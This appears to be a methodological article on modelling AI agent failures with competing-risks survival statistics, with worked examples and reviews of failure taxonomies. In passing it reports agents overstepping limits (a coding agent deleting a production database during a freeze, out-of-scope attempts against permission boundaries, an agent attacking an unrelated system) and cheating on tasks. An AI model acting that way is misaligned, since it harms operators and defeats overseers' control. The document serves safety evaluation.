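# Modelling AI failure modes as competing risks in incident and evaluation data

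## Hazards, competing events and two kinds of AI failure data

Competing-risks analysis is a set of statistical methods within survival analysis, the study of how long something lasts before an event ends it. The methods apply when several kinds of event could end it. Medical statisticians use them to study patients who may die of any of several diseases, and reliability engineers use them to study machines that may break in any of several places. AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools, can fail in a similar way. An attempt at a task can go wrong through several mechanisms, and the first to act often ends the attempt before another can appear.

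Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that books business travel. Call one attempt by the agent at one task, from start to end, a run, and let each tool call count as a step. Many runs end with the right ticket. In others the booking service returns an unclear reply, the agent sends the order again, and the company pays for two seats. Or the agent, which learned its job on trips where the cheapest fare always arrived in time, buys the cheapest fare during a strike and the traveller misses the meeting. Or an employee tells it to book and cancel trips in a colleague's name so as to pocket the refunds, and the agent complies. Two offices each log 1,000 runs, with these invented results:

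| How the run ended | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 700 | 850 |
| Tool error (the double booking) | 200 | 75 |
| Misuse (the refund fraud) | 60 | 45 |
| Misgeneralization (the strike) | 40 | 30 |

Misgeneralization accounts for 40 of the 300 failures in office A (13%) and 30 of the 150 in office B (20%). But its risk is higher in office A, where it occurs in 4% of runs, compared with 3% in office B. An analyst who received only the failures would send the engineers to the wrong office. Misgeneralization's share is measured against all failures, so it is higher where other failures are rarer, and tool errors are much rarer in office B.

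Epidemiologists know the same problem from proportionate mortality, the share of deaths due to a given cause. *The Occurrence of Disease*, a chapter of the textbook *Gordis Epidemiology*, compares two communities in which heart disease causes 30% of deaths. The death rate from all causes is 20 per 1,000 in one community and 10 per 1,000 in the other, so the death rate from heart disease is 6 per 1,000 in the first and 3 per 1,000 in the second. Shares and rates can even rank two groups in opposite orders, as they do for the two offices. A University of Pittsburgh lecture gives the example of accidents, which can make up a larger share of deaths among the young although the death rate from accidents is higher among the old.

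### Misuse, misgeneralization and tool error

A failure mode, or cause, is the mechanism to which an analyst attributes a failure. The three modes in the table differ in where the failure starts.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Its example is a system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. The system need not malfunction. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), correct instruction-following cannot by itself prevent the harm, because the user supplies the harmful objective. A log of a misuse run can therefore look exactly like a log of a success until someone judges the request.

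Misgeneralization starts in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts an earlier definition, in which an agent performs competently but pursues an unintended goal on inputs unlike those it trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also have missed the coin, but that would not be misgeneralization, because the definition requires competence. Misspecification is a different fault, in which the developer or user sets a goal that is only an imperfect proxy for the intended one.

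Tool errors occur in the exchange between an agent and the software it calls. One taxonomy in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, divides them into choosing the wrong tool, giving it missing or made-up inputs, errors in execution, and misreading the output. Lia and Dipta (2026) tested a close counterpart of the double booking in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They made a call that changes stored data return a generic server error, with no indication of whether the change had gone through. An agent should check before trying again, since repeating the call may make the change twice. With this fault alone, the weaker models failed about 34% of the tasks they had passed without it, a larger share than for any of the other three kinds of trouble in the experiment. Stronger models were most affected by instructions from a person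 who had no authority over the task, so the ranking of causes can change from one model to the next.

The mechanisms can overlap. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas, which include misuse and misalignment, are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own model weights. The standard statistical model, described in *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006), a review of the theory for reliability engineers, assumes that each failure belongs to exactly one type. Anyone applying these methods to AI failures therefore needs a rule for assigning each failure to one cause before counting any.

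### The basic quantities

Let T be the step at which a run ends and C the way it ends. A terminal event is any event that ends observation of a run. Success is a terminal event, and so is a safe stop, in which the agent declares that it cannot do the task or hands it to a human. The letter k stands for any one terminal event. T need not be clock time. Lindqvist allows any measure that never decreases as time passes, such as cycles or kilometres, and for agents a count of steps is often the natural choice. Six terms cover most of the theory.

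- The survival function is the probability that a run is still going after step t: S(t) = P(T > t).
- The risk set at step t contains the runs still under observation and without a terminal event when that step begins: R(t) = {runs i with Xᵢ ≥ t}, where Xᵢ is the last step observed in run i.
- The hazard is the probability that a run ends at step t, given that it has got that far: h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).
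- The cause-specific hazard is the part of the hazard that belongs to ending k: hₖ(t) = P(T = t and C = k | T ≥ t).
- The cumulative incidence of k is the probability that a run has ended in that way by step t, with all the other endings in operation: Fₖ(t) = P(T ≤ t and C = k).
- Right censoring means that observation stops after some step c while the run is still going, which leaves only a lower limit on the event time: T > c.

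"Survival" here means only that a run has not yet succeeded or failed. A run that succeeds at step 4 leaves the risk set at step 4, just as a run that fails at that step does.

This example shows how hazard differs from incidence. If 1,000 runs start and 50 end at step 1, 20 of them in a tool error, the cause-specific hazard of tool error at that step is 20/1,000, or 2%. The risk set at step 2 is the remaining 950 runs. If 19 of these end in a tool error at that step, the hazard is still 2%, although the count has fallen. The cumulative incidence by step 2 is 39 of the original 1,000 runs, or 3.9%.

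Cumulative incidence can also change while the hazard stays the same. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 runs end in tool errors during the first nine steps and that no other run ends before step 10, where the agent meets an itinerary unlike anything in its training. Of the 600 runs that reach step 10, 5% misgeneralize, which makes 30 runs and a cumulative incidence of 3%. The company then repairs the booking tool, and all 1,000 runs reach step 10. If 5% still misgeneralize, that makes 50 runs, and the incidence rises to 5% with no change in the hazard. A monthly failure report would show misgeneralization getting worse after an unrelated repair. However, the rate may not stay at 5%. If the booking tool used to fail mainly on odd itineraries, the 400 additional runs are more prone to misgeneralize than the rest, and the incidence will rise further.

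Right censoring is routine in agent studies because evaluators set a budget, the maximum number of steps in a run. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) recorded the first step at which an agent claimed a reward that it should have waited for. If an agent had not claimed by step 20, when the episode stopped, they recorded it as censored at 20. The run still counted towards the hazard at each of the 20 steps, and they did not have to guess what the agent would have done next. Their study had only one terminal event. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, extends the approach to runs that can end in approved completion, a safe stop or an action outside the agent's permitted scope, with censoring when the budget runs out.

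### What "competing" means, and where the idea comes from

Two events compete when one prevents the other from occurring. Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (2026), in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, give the example of a patient who dies of a heart attack and so cannot later have a stroke. Competing causes need not influence each other. ASTM's *E3159* (2021), an industrial standard on reliability, gives the example of a tyre that can fail from a puncture, ordinary wear or a manufacturing anomaly.

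Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, calls two events semi-competing when only one of them prevents the other from happening later. For example, death rules out a later infection, but a patient can still die after an infection. Similarly, an AI agent's run may continue after a blocked attempt to open a forbidden file, but the agent can make no further attempts once the run ends.

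Treating competing events as censoring overestimates risk. In a study of relapse, it means counting a patient who died of the treatment as someone whose follow-up merely stopped, which amounts to assuming that the dead patients would have gone on to relapse at the same rate as the living. In Kim's example of 81 transplant patients, this method gives a three-year risk of 58% for death from the treatment and 50% for relapse, a total of 108% for two events that exclude each other. The correct figures are 50% for death and 30% for relapse. Larger samples do not remove the error. Among 156,245 Danish patients with a first blood clot in a vein, Sørensen and colleagues estimated a ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death of 30.7% when they treated deaths from other causes as censoring, and 23.5% when they treated them as competing events. The same problem arises in estimating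 misgeneralization at step 8 when some runs end with a tool error at step 3.

According to *Mathematical epidemiology*, a history of the field, John Graunt first approached the subject of competing risks in 1662, when he compared the risks of dying from various diseases in London's weekly Bills of Mortality. In 1760 Daniel Bernoulli asked how much longer people would live if smallpox vanished and every other cause of death stayed as it was. Gosztonyi (2021) retraces his calculation in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*. Bernoulli took Edmond Halley's table of deaths in Breslau and assumed that anyone who had not yet had smallpox caught it with probability 1/8 each year and, once infected, died of it with probability 1/8. Life expectancy at birth came out at 26 years and 7 months with smallpox and 29 years and 8 months without it. Nobody had recorded the ages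 of those who died of smallpox, so he had to assume the disease was equally deadly at every age. Jean d'Alembert objected the same year that both probabilities must vary with age, and that it was unreasonable to build such a model without the data. The same objection applies to modelling AI agent failures from logs that record the cause of a failure but not the step at which it happened.

Engineers first met the problem in series systems, which stop when any one part fails. In a reliability handbook, NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, traces the basic formula to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. The formula multiplies the reliabilities of the parts to get the reliability of the system, so a hundred parts that each work 99% of the time give a system that works only about 37% of the time. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the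 engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, uses the competing-risk model to apply this logic to the failure modes within a single component. The component fails when the first of its modes reaches failure, and the model assumes that the modes are independent. Lindqvist finds that assumption dubious in many applications, since parts share loads, surroundings and maintenance crews. It looks no safer for AI agents, because a hard or unfamiliar task can plausibly raise the chance of both a tool error and misgeneralization.

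### Evaluations and incident reports

Data on AI failures come from evaluations and incident reports, which differ in how they treat successful runs. In an evaluation, researchers choose the tasks, start every run and grade every run. Lia and Dipta, for instance, tested 16 models on 3,678 variants of everyday computer tasks. They graded each run for success and separately labelled the kinds of failure that occurred along the way, so a run that passed could still carry a failure label. Because the data include the passes, they could estimate risk, and they found that the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% once all four kinds of trouble were present.

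An incident database records only failures. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes this event among 487 records collected from public disclosures. It has no records of sessions in which a similar agent left the database alone, so nobody can use it to calculate how often such deletions happen. Kumar and colleagues describe the collection as a selected corpus, unsuitable for estimating failure rates.

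Its percentages depend on who files the reports. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. These include 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary, but only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If security researchers had filed another 285 records with the same proportion of real harm, the overall share would have dropped to about 24% without any change in how agents behave.

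Evaluations have their own selection problem, since the designer decides which causes of failure can occur. Kumar and colleagues point out that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material that an agent reads, begin with an attacker, while their own registry contains 92 failures with no adversary. The problem is especially clear for misuse, because its incidence depends on how many malicious requests the evaluators write in a test and how many users make outside it. A good evaluation can measure how often an agent complies with such requests, but not how often users make them.

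Evaluators also don't usually publish the step-by-step records that the definitions above require. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found none that reported every field needed to estimate the competing hazards; 79 did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed. The 22 incident reports in the same audit, written after an agent had overstepped its limits, described the attempt that succeeded but did not count earlier attempts or those that the environment blocked.

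Whether the risk of each mechanism can be estimated separately from records like these, and under which assumptions, depends partly on which risk is meant. One is how often runs end in misgeneralization while tool errors and misuse also operate, which someone could observe. Another is how often they would do so if the other mechanisms were gone, which is Bernoulli's question. Lindqvist warns that data on when and how each unit failed do not in general answer that question. To answer it, an analyst must add an assumption about how the causes depend on one another, and the same data cannot test that assumption.

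## Deciding what counts as a cause and what ends a run

Each of these is the risk of a particular cause, so its value depends on how the analyst separates one cause from another. At every step, the cause-specific hazards must add up to the overall hazard. This requires categories that are exclusive, so that each run that ends has exactly one ending, and exhaustive, so that every possible ending has a category. Suppose 1,000 runs start and 100 fail at the first step, a hazard of 10%. If labellers tick every mechanism they find and make 140 ticks, the separate "hazards" add up to 14%. If the list has a gap, runs that fit no category drop out of the data or end up in the nearest one. Adding "other" makes any list exhaustive, though a large "other" category suggests a poor list.

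When several things contribute to a failure, coders need a rule for choosing which one to count as the cause. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and gave each a single primary failure mode, the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. They noted other contributors but did not count them, so their counts add up to 1,331. The rule still leaves room for judgement. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the detector's unreliability as primary and the lack of a human check as a contributor. Another coder could apply the same rule and choose the missing check, because it came after the false alarm and was closer to the harm.

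In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 incidents for 12 failure modes, recording every mode that the sources supported rather than a single cause per incident. The five modes that arise while an agent is working account for 692 codes, before counting the other seven. Recording every mode suits their aim of describing the forms that failure takes, but the resulting counts cannot be used in a competing-risks model.

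The analyst must also settle the definitions before counting anything. Otherwise, a developer whose new version shows more tool errors can decide, in good faith, that vague instructions caused the borderline cases. Wang and colleagues revised their modes through more than sixteen rounds on a random subset of 200 incidents before they froze the list. They then screened 280 incidents that their search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the study. All 23 fit an existing mode, which is decent evidence that the list is exhaustive for this kind of material. Their final counts include the 200 incidents they used to build the list. That does little harm in a descriptive study, but anyone comparing hazards between two models should build the list on one set of runs and count failures on another.

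The event needs a definition too. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a template with four blanks: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. They tried it on conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, but estimated that those entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. Because one entry can cover many conversations, analysts have to define the unit before they can count incidents.

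### When several causes hold of one run

Misuse, misgeneralization and tool error overlap because misuse concerns who intended the harm, misgeneralization concerns why the model acted as it did, and tool error concerns which component broke. All three labels can be correct for one incident, as in this case at the travel company. An employee tells the agent to cancel a colleague's trip and send the refund to him instead of the colleague. In training, every cancellation request came from the traveller, so the agent learned to carry out any cancellation, not just those the traveller wants, and it now does so competently. The refund service returns an unclear reply, so the agent sends the request again and the company pays twice.

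Imagine that labellers go through 100 failed runs and tick every mechanism that applies. They find misuse alone in 10 runs, misgeneralization alone in 15 and tool error alone in 40. Another 12 runs combine misuse with tool error, 8 combine misuse with misgeneralization, 10 combine misgeneralization with tool error, and 5 show all three. The counts then depend on the rule:

| Rule | Misuse | Misgeneralization | Tool error | Mixed | Total |
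|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick every mechanism | 35 | 38 | 67 | – | 140 |
| Hierarchy: misuse, then misgeneralization, then tool error | 35 | 25 | 40 | – | 100 |
| Hierarchy: tool error, then misgeneralization, then misuse | 10 | 23 | 67 | – | 100 |
| Joint category | 10 | 15 | 40 | 35 | 100 |
| First fault | 35 | 19 | 46 | – | 100 |

In hierarchical coding, the labeller checks for causes in a fixed order and records the first that applies. This is quick and gives every run one cause, but a cause low in the order is counted only when none above it applies. Misuse accounts for 35 runs or 10 depending on the order, which is a policy choice. A security team would probably put misuse first, and the engineers who maintain the booking tool would then see only 40 of the 67 runs in which the tool went wrong.

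A joint category treats a combination of mechanisms as a cause in its own right. Giving each combination its own category preserves all the information but leaves fewer failures in each category. Three mechanisms make seven categories, and the run with all three faults would be in a category of only five failures, far too few to estimate a hazard at each step. Fourteen mechanisms would make 16,383 categories. Grouping all the combinations as "mixed" avoids such small categories, but 35 of the 100 failures would then have a label from which an engineer couldn't tell what to repair.

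Under a first-fault rule, the cause is the mechanism that appears first in the log. This rule is closest to the idea of competing risks, in which the first event determines the outcome. The table assumes that malicious requests open the run, so misuse always comes first when it is present, and that a tool error comes first in 6 of the 10 runs that combine it with misgeneralization alone. The rule requires logs with step numbers and a decision about when a wrong goal "appears", which may be long before the agent acts on it. It also ignores everything after the first fault, even though a later fault may be what made the run fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which several agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Failures to recover or to reach a sound joint decision were dominant, ahead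 of isolated mistakes in the first round, and many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's replies.

### Four published schemes

Researchers have already built many taxonomies of AI failure, but for different purposes, and one that works well for diagnosis may be unusable as a list of competing causes. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, sorts the taxonomies in its field into three groups, based on the structure of the system, the stage of execution or the causal history of the failure.

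*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), based on how seven multi-agent frameworks behaved on more than 200 tasks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in system design, such as failing to recognise when to stop; misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification; and faults in checking the work, such as ending too soon. A single run can show several modes. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 runs in which agents tried to diagnose faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 distinct modes with the strongest of three models and 5.3 with the weakest.

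Some of these modes do no harm. One model repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, since an agent may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service has stabilized. A first-fault rule would often count the repetition as the cause of a failure. Sebin and colleagues try to separate fatal modes from recoverable ones by comparing failed runs with successful ones, but their article describes incorrect verification as one model's most common fatal failure and also lists it among the recoverable modes. Such a comparison can show that a mode is more frequent in failed runs, but not which fault ended a given run.

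MAST is also not exhaustive outside the systems it was built for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep their own private context, and some of its failure modes, such as "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. MAST modes such as a conversation reset require a shared process, so they cannot occur when the agents have none.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) sort failures into four levels by where they arise. The first is the technical component, such as the model or a data source. The second is the operational loop, in which the agent chooses tools, checks results and decides when to stop. The third is the agent's conduct, meaning whether it stayed within its authority, and the fourth is the network of agents and the governance around it. They call the levels complementary, since a severe incident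 may span all four. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part appears to have failed. Tool error falls under two levels, because a broken interface belongs to the first and choosing the wrong tool belongs to the second. An analyst who used the levels as causes would therefore have to split tool error, which other taxonomies treat as one category.

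The causal taxonomy in MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what competing-risks methods require. It codes separately whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each variable takes exactly one value, and "other" is always available. Because intent and origin are separate variables, the taxonomy avoids confusing who intended harm with which part broke. But the repository classifies descriptions of risks found in 74 documents, not the endings of runs. Its "other" category for the causing entity, which holds 21% of the coded risks, also combines risks that arise from humans and AI together with risks whose source the document left unclear. The double refund would therefore get the same code as a case whose source is unclear.

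*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a taxonomy of goals, methods and failures for the AI Incident Database. An annotator identifies what the system was for, then how it worked, then the technical reasons it failed, and marks each tag as "known" or "potential". The first 41 incidents had an average of 3.78 technical failure causes each, and about half of all the tags were only potential. The list of tags isn't fixed in advance, so an incident coded in 2022 may lack a tag that someone introduced later. Annotators also consult the tags on earlier incidents with similar goals, which is sensible when a news report has few technical details but is likely to make common tags more common.

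None of the four can serve as a list of competing causes without further work. An analyst can still usefully start with tags from MAST or the incident database's taxonomy, then apply a rule such as those in the table. How far two labellers would agree on the result is a separate problem.

### What ends a run

The analyst also has to decide which events end a run. Bouke's three main endings are authorized completion, a safe stop and an out-of-scope effect, in which one of the agent's actions changes something outside its permitted scope. Ordinary continuation and blocked attempts do not end the run. In a blocked attempt, the agent targets something outside its scope but the boundary holds. If a monitor can terminate runs, termination by the monitor is a fourth ending. A residual category covers any other ending.

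The operator or the environment defines the scope, and an action outside it counts as an out-of-scope effect regardless of intent. A labeller therefore needs the log and the permissions but doesn't have to infer the agent's motives. For the same reason, the states contain little information about causes. At the travel company, the refund fraud is an out-of-scope effect if the permissions forbid touching a colleague's bookings. The double booking and the missed meeting are within scope and would fit best in the residual category, although they are plainly failures. Bouke's states suit studies of whether agents stay within their permissions. A study of failure in general would do better to keep success and safe stops as endings and divide the failures by mechanism.

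Safe stops need their own category because they compete with harm. Let s, g and e be the per-step hazards of completion, a safe stop and an out-of-scope effect. If these hazards are constant and nothing else, such as a budget, can end the run, the probability that it ends in an out-of-scope effect is e/(s + g + e). Suppose a task has no permitted solution, so s = 0, and e is 2%. An agent that never stops will eventually cause an out-of-scope effect in every run. If it also stops safely at 2% per step, half the runs end in an out-of-scope effect, and at 6% a quarter do, even though e is unchanged. In an experiment that Bouke cites, allowing OpenAI's GPT-5 to flag a task for a human cut its rate of cheating from 54% to 9%. The totals cannot show whether the agent merely stopped before it would have cheated or also became less inclined to cheat.

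A safe stop also depends on software that carries out the model's request to stop. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, failed because of a misconfiguration, and tried to give up seven more times. No safe stop took place, so someone who looked only at how the run ended might think the model never tried. Bouke recommends recording attempts to stop as well as stops.

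### Separating the attempt from its effect

The hazard of an out-of-scope effect is the product of two probabilities:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that an agent still running makes an out-of-scope attempt at a given step, and b is the probability that the attempt takes effect, which Bouke calls the boundary's yield. The product is exact because both probabilities refer to the same step, risk set and history. If 500 runs are still going, 40 make an out-of-scope attempt and 10 of those attempts take effect, then a is 8%, b is 25% and e is 2%. The other 30 attempts are blocked, and those runs continue.

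Those 30 runs make it possible to estimate a and b separately. Blocked attempts occur with probability a(1 − b), here 6%, and effects with probability ab, here 2%. Their sum gives a, and dividing the probability of an effect by a gives b. If the log contained only effects, the same 2% could come from an agent that seldom tries but always succeeds (a = 2%, b = 100%) or from one that tries at half of its steps but is nearly always blocked (a = 50%, b = 4%). The first case calls for better permissions, while in the second the permissions already work well and the agent's behaviour is the larger problem.

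Training and instructions act mainly on a, and permissions and isolation mainly on b. Halving either one halves e if the other stays the same. Bouke cautions that the formula does not causally separate the agent from its environment, because what an agent attempts depends on what the environment offers and on which earlier attempts it blocked. If an operator halves b, blocked agents may try more often, and e would then fall by less than half.

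Two studies cited by Bouke counted both attempts and effects. In one, 82% of runs contained a prohibited attempt and 41% a prohibited effect. In the other, 23 of 25 runs contained an attempt and 3 an effect. Of the runs with an attempt, then, 50% in the first study and 13% in the second also had an effect. Where agents retry, these percentages overstate the chance that a single attempt takes effect, because a run can contain several attempts. For example, if each attempt independently has a 25% chance of taking effect, an agent that tries up to five times has a 76% chance of succeeding. The two percentages therefore cannot be used in a model that works step by step.

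### Repeated failures, recoveries and stops after harm

Competing-risks methods describe only the first terminal event, so they suit a run, which ends once, but not a deployed system that fails, is repaired and goes back to work. For repeated failures, Pan and colleagues recommend a recurrent-event model, which tracks N(t), the number of failures up to time t. Repairs include retraining the model, tightening a policy, and any change that a self-improving system makes to itself and keeps. Time can be measured in task-hours or tool calls. An engineer can compare the failure rate before and after a fix by including the model version and the tools in use as covariates.

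If four copies of the booking agent each run for 1,000 task-hours and fail 0, 1, 1 and 6 times, the mean cumulative function (the average number of failures per system up to a given time) reaches 2 by the end. An analysis of first failures would use only three of the eight failures. It would also miss that one copy had most of them, perhaps because its office gives it harder trips. Recurrent-event models can count failures separately for each cause, so they need an exclusive and exhaustive list of causes just as much as competing-risks models do.

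A multi-state model is the right choice when a run can hit a fault and recover. Its states might be "working", "faulted", "succeeded" and "failed", and each move between states has its own hazard. The hazard of recovery at step t is the probability that a run that is "faulted" when the step begins returns to "working" during it. Two agents might each fail through tool errors in 30 of 1,000 runs. The first has a tool fault in 40 runs and recovers in 10 of them, while the second has one in 300 runs and recovers in 270. A competing-risks analysis of final failures gives both agents an incidence of 3%. An analysis that treats the first fault as the end of the run gives 4% for the first agent and 30% for the second. Only the multi-state model shows that the first agent needs to handle faults better and the second needs a more reliable tool.

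A competing-risks record also omits a stop that comes after harm, because the run ends at the out-of-scope effect. In one incident that Bouke examined, an Anthropic research model stopped its attack after identifying the system it had compromised as unrelated to its exercise. A multi-state model can record that stop as a transition from "out-of-scope effect" to "stopped", so an analyst can distinguish an agent that stops soon after causing harm from one that carries on.

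Sometimes the choice depends on the test software rather than the agent. In a benchmark of agents that answer questions by searching, further searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of initially correct refusals. If the software ends the run when the agent refuses, the refusal is a terminal event and competing-risks methods apply. If the agent may go on searching, the refusal is a state it can leave. Adding states to the model requires more data, because each state has its own risk set. Of the first booking agent's 1,000 runs, only the 40 that met a fault can be used to estimate how well it recovers.

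## Estimating hazards and cumulative incidence from step records

Once every run has exactly one ending and the log records the step at which it occurred, the analyst counts n(t), the runs in the risk set at each step t, and dₖ(t), the runs in that set that end by cause k at that step. Three formulas turn these counts into estimates.

- The cause-specific hazard is the fraction of the risk set that ends by cause k: hₖ(t) = dₖ(t)/n(t).
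- The survival function is the product of the chances of getting through each step: S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]. Here h(t) is the total hazard, the sum of hₖ(t) over all endings, and S(0) = 1.
- The cumulative incidence is a sum over steps: Fₖ(t) = hₖ(1)S(0) + hₖ(2)S(1) + … + hₖ(t)S(t − 1).

The third formula is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, published in 1978. To end by cause k at step 5, a run must first get through four steps without ending, which has probability S(4), and then end by cause k, which has probability hₖ(5). A run can end only once, so the probabilities for different steps can be added.

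In *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) teach clinicians the same calculation in two stages. They first find the probability of having escaped every kind of event so far, then multiply it by the hazard of the event of interest. Neither stage requires the causes to be independent. *Competing Risks Analysis*, the guide to the Python survival analysis package SurPyval, explains that each hazard can be estimated however the causes are related, because it involves only units that are observably still at risk.

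### A worked example with 200 runs

Suppose an evaluator starts 200 runs of the booking agent with a budget of three steps. None of the requests is malicious and the agent never stops early, so a run can end only in tool error, misgeneralization or success. After step 2, 90 runs are still going, and an unrelated outage cuts off 30 of them. Another 30 are still going when the budget runs out. The table gives the number of runs that end in each way, with the hazard in brackets.

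| Step | At risk | Tool error | Misgeneralization | Success | Total hazard | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 15 (10%) | 30 (20%) | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) | 18 (30%) | 50% | 22.5% |

The hazard of tool error is 10% at every step, but it applies to fewer runs each time. It adds 10% × 100% = 10 points to the cumulative incidence at step 1, 10% × 75% = 7.5 points at step 2 and 10% × 45% = 4.5 points at step 3, for a total of 22%. The same calculation gives 5 + 7.5 + 4.5 = 17% for misgeneralization and 10 + 15 + 13.5 = 38.5% for success. These total 77.5%, and the remaining 22.5% of runs are unresolved at the end of the budget. The incidences and the unresolved share always add up to 100%, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

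The raw shares are lower, at 20.5% for tool errors (41 of 200 runs) and 15.5% for misgeneralizations (31 of 200). They are too low because they treat the 30 interrupted runs as if none could have failed at step 3. Dropping those runs gives 41/170, or 24.1%, for tool errors, which is too high because it discards runs that had completed two steps without failing. The Aalen–Johansen estimator keeps them in the risk set for those two steps. At step 3, it in effect weights each of the 60 observed runs by 1.5 to represent the 90 that would have been there without the interruptions. The six tool errors at that step then count as nine, which gives a total of 20 + 15 + 9 = 44 of 200 runs, or 22%.

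This correction assumes that the interrupted runs would have ended like the others, which is doubtful when runs are not lost at random. Sometimes the loss is too small to matter, as in *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe et al., 2026), which tested agents on simulated email, calendar and document services and lost 36 of 7,260 planned trials to infrastructure failures.

A common mistake is to multiply the hazard by S(t) instead of S(t − 1). SurPyval's guide warns that this removes the units that fail at step t before counting them. In the example, it would lower the estimated incidence of tool error from 22% to about 14%.

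### Why one minus Kaplan–Meier goes wrong

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the product formula for survival given above, usually applied to a single kind of event. An analyst interested only in tool errors might apply it to those errors and count every other ending as censoring. The survival curve for tool error then falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and one minus that is 27.1%. Repeating this for the other endings gives the last row below.

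| Method | Tool error | Misgeneralization | Success | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalen–Johansen | 22% | 17% | 38.5% | 77.5% |
| Raw shares of 200 runs | 20.5% | 15.5% | 34% | 70% |
| Shares of the 170 uninterrupted runs | 24.1% | 18.2% | 40% | 82.4% |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 27.1% | 23.1% | 49.6% | 99.8% |

The error begins at step 2. By then 10% of runs have ended in a tool error, so the Kaplan–Meier calculation applies the 10% hazard to the other 90%. But only 75% of runs are still going, since others have succeeded or misgeneralized and can no longer have a tool error. The calculation therefore adds 9 percentage points instead of 7.5. At step 3 it applies the hazard to 81% of runs when only 45% remain, so it adds 8.1 points instead of 4.5.

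The three figures sum to 99.8%, even though an estimated 22.5% of runs are still going at the end of the budget. A total below 100% therefore does not prove that the method is sound.

The hazards in this calculation are correct, because counting other endings as censoring is a valid way to estimate a cause-specific hazard. The mistake is reading one minus the resulting curve as the probability of tool error when all causes operate. The 27.1% would be the risk of tool error if nothing else could end a run, provided that the causes act independently.

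Espuny-Pujol (2026) derives a formula for the total excess in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*. It gives the excess as overall survival, minus the sum of the separate Kaplan–Meier survival curves, plus the number of endings less one. For the 200 runs this is 0.225 − (0.729 + 0.7695 + 0.504) + 2 = 0.2225, or 22.25 percentage points. Ordinary survival software produces all of these curves, so a reader can apply the formula to a published analysis that reports them.

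The size of the error depends on the order of events as well as their number. In one of Espuny-Pujol's examples, 30 of 100 patients relapse, 40 die without relapse and 30 reach the end of the study, so the risk of relapse is 30%. If every relapse comes before the first death, one minus Kaplan–Meier also gives 30%. If all the deaths come first, only 60 patients remain when the relapses begin, and the estimate is 30/60, or 50%. Completing a task rules out a later failure on it, just as death rules out a later relapse. When an agent completes many tasks early, the method therefore overstates the risk of its later failures, and it can make the faster of two agents look more dangerous.

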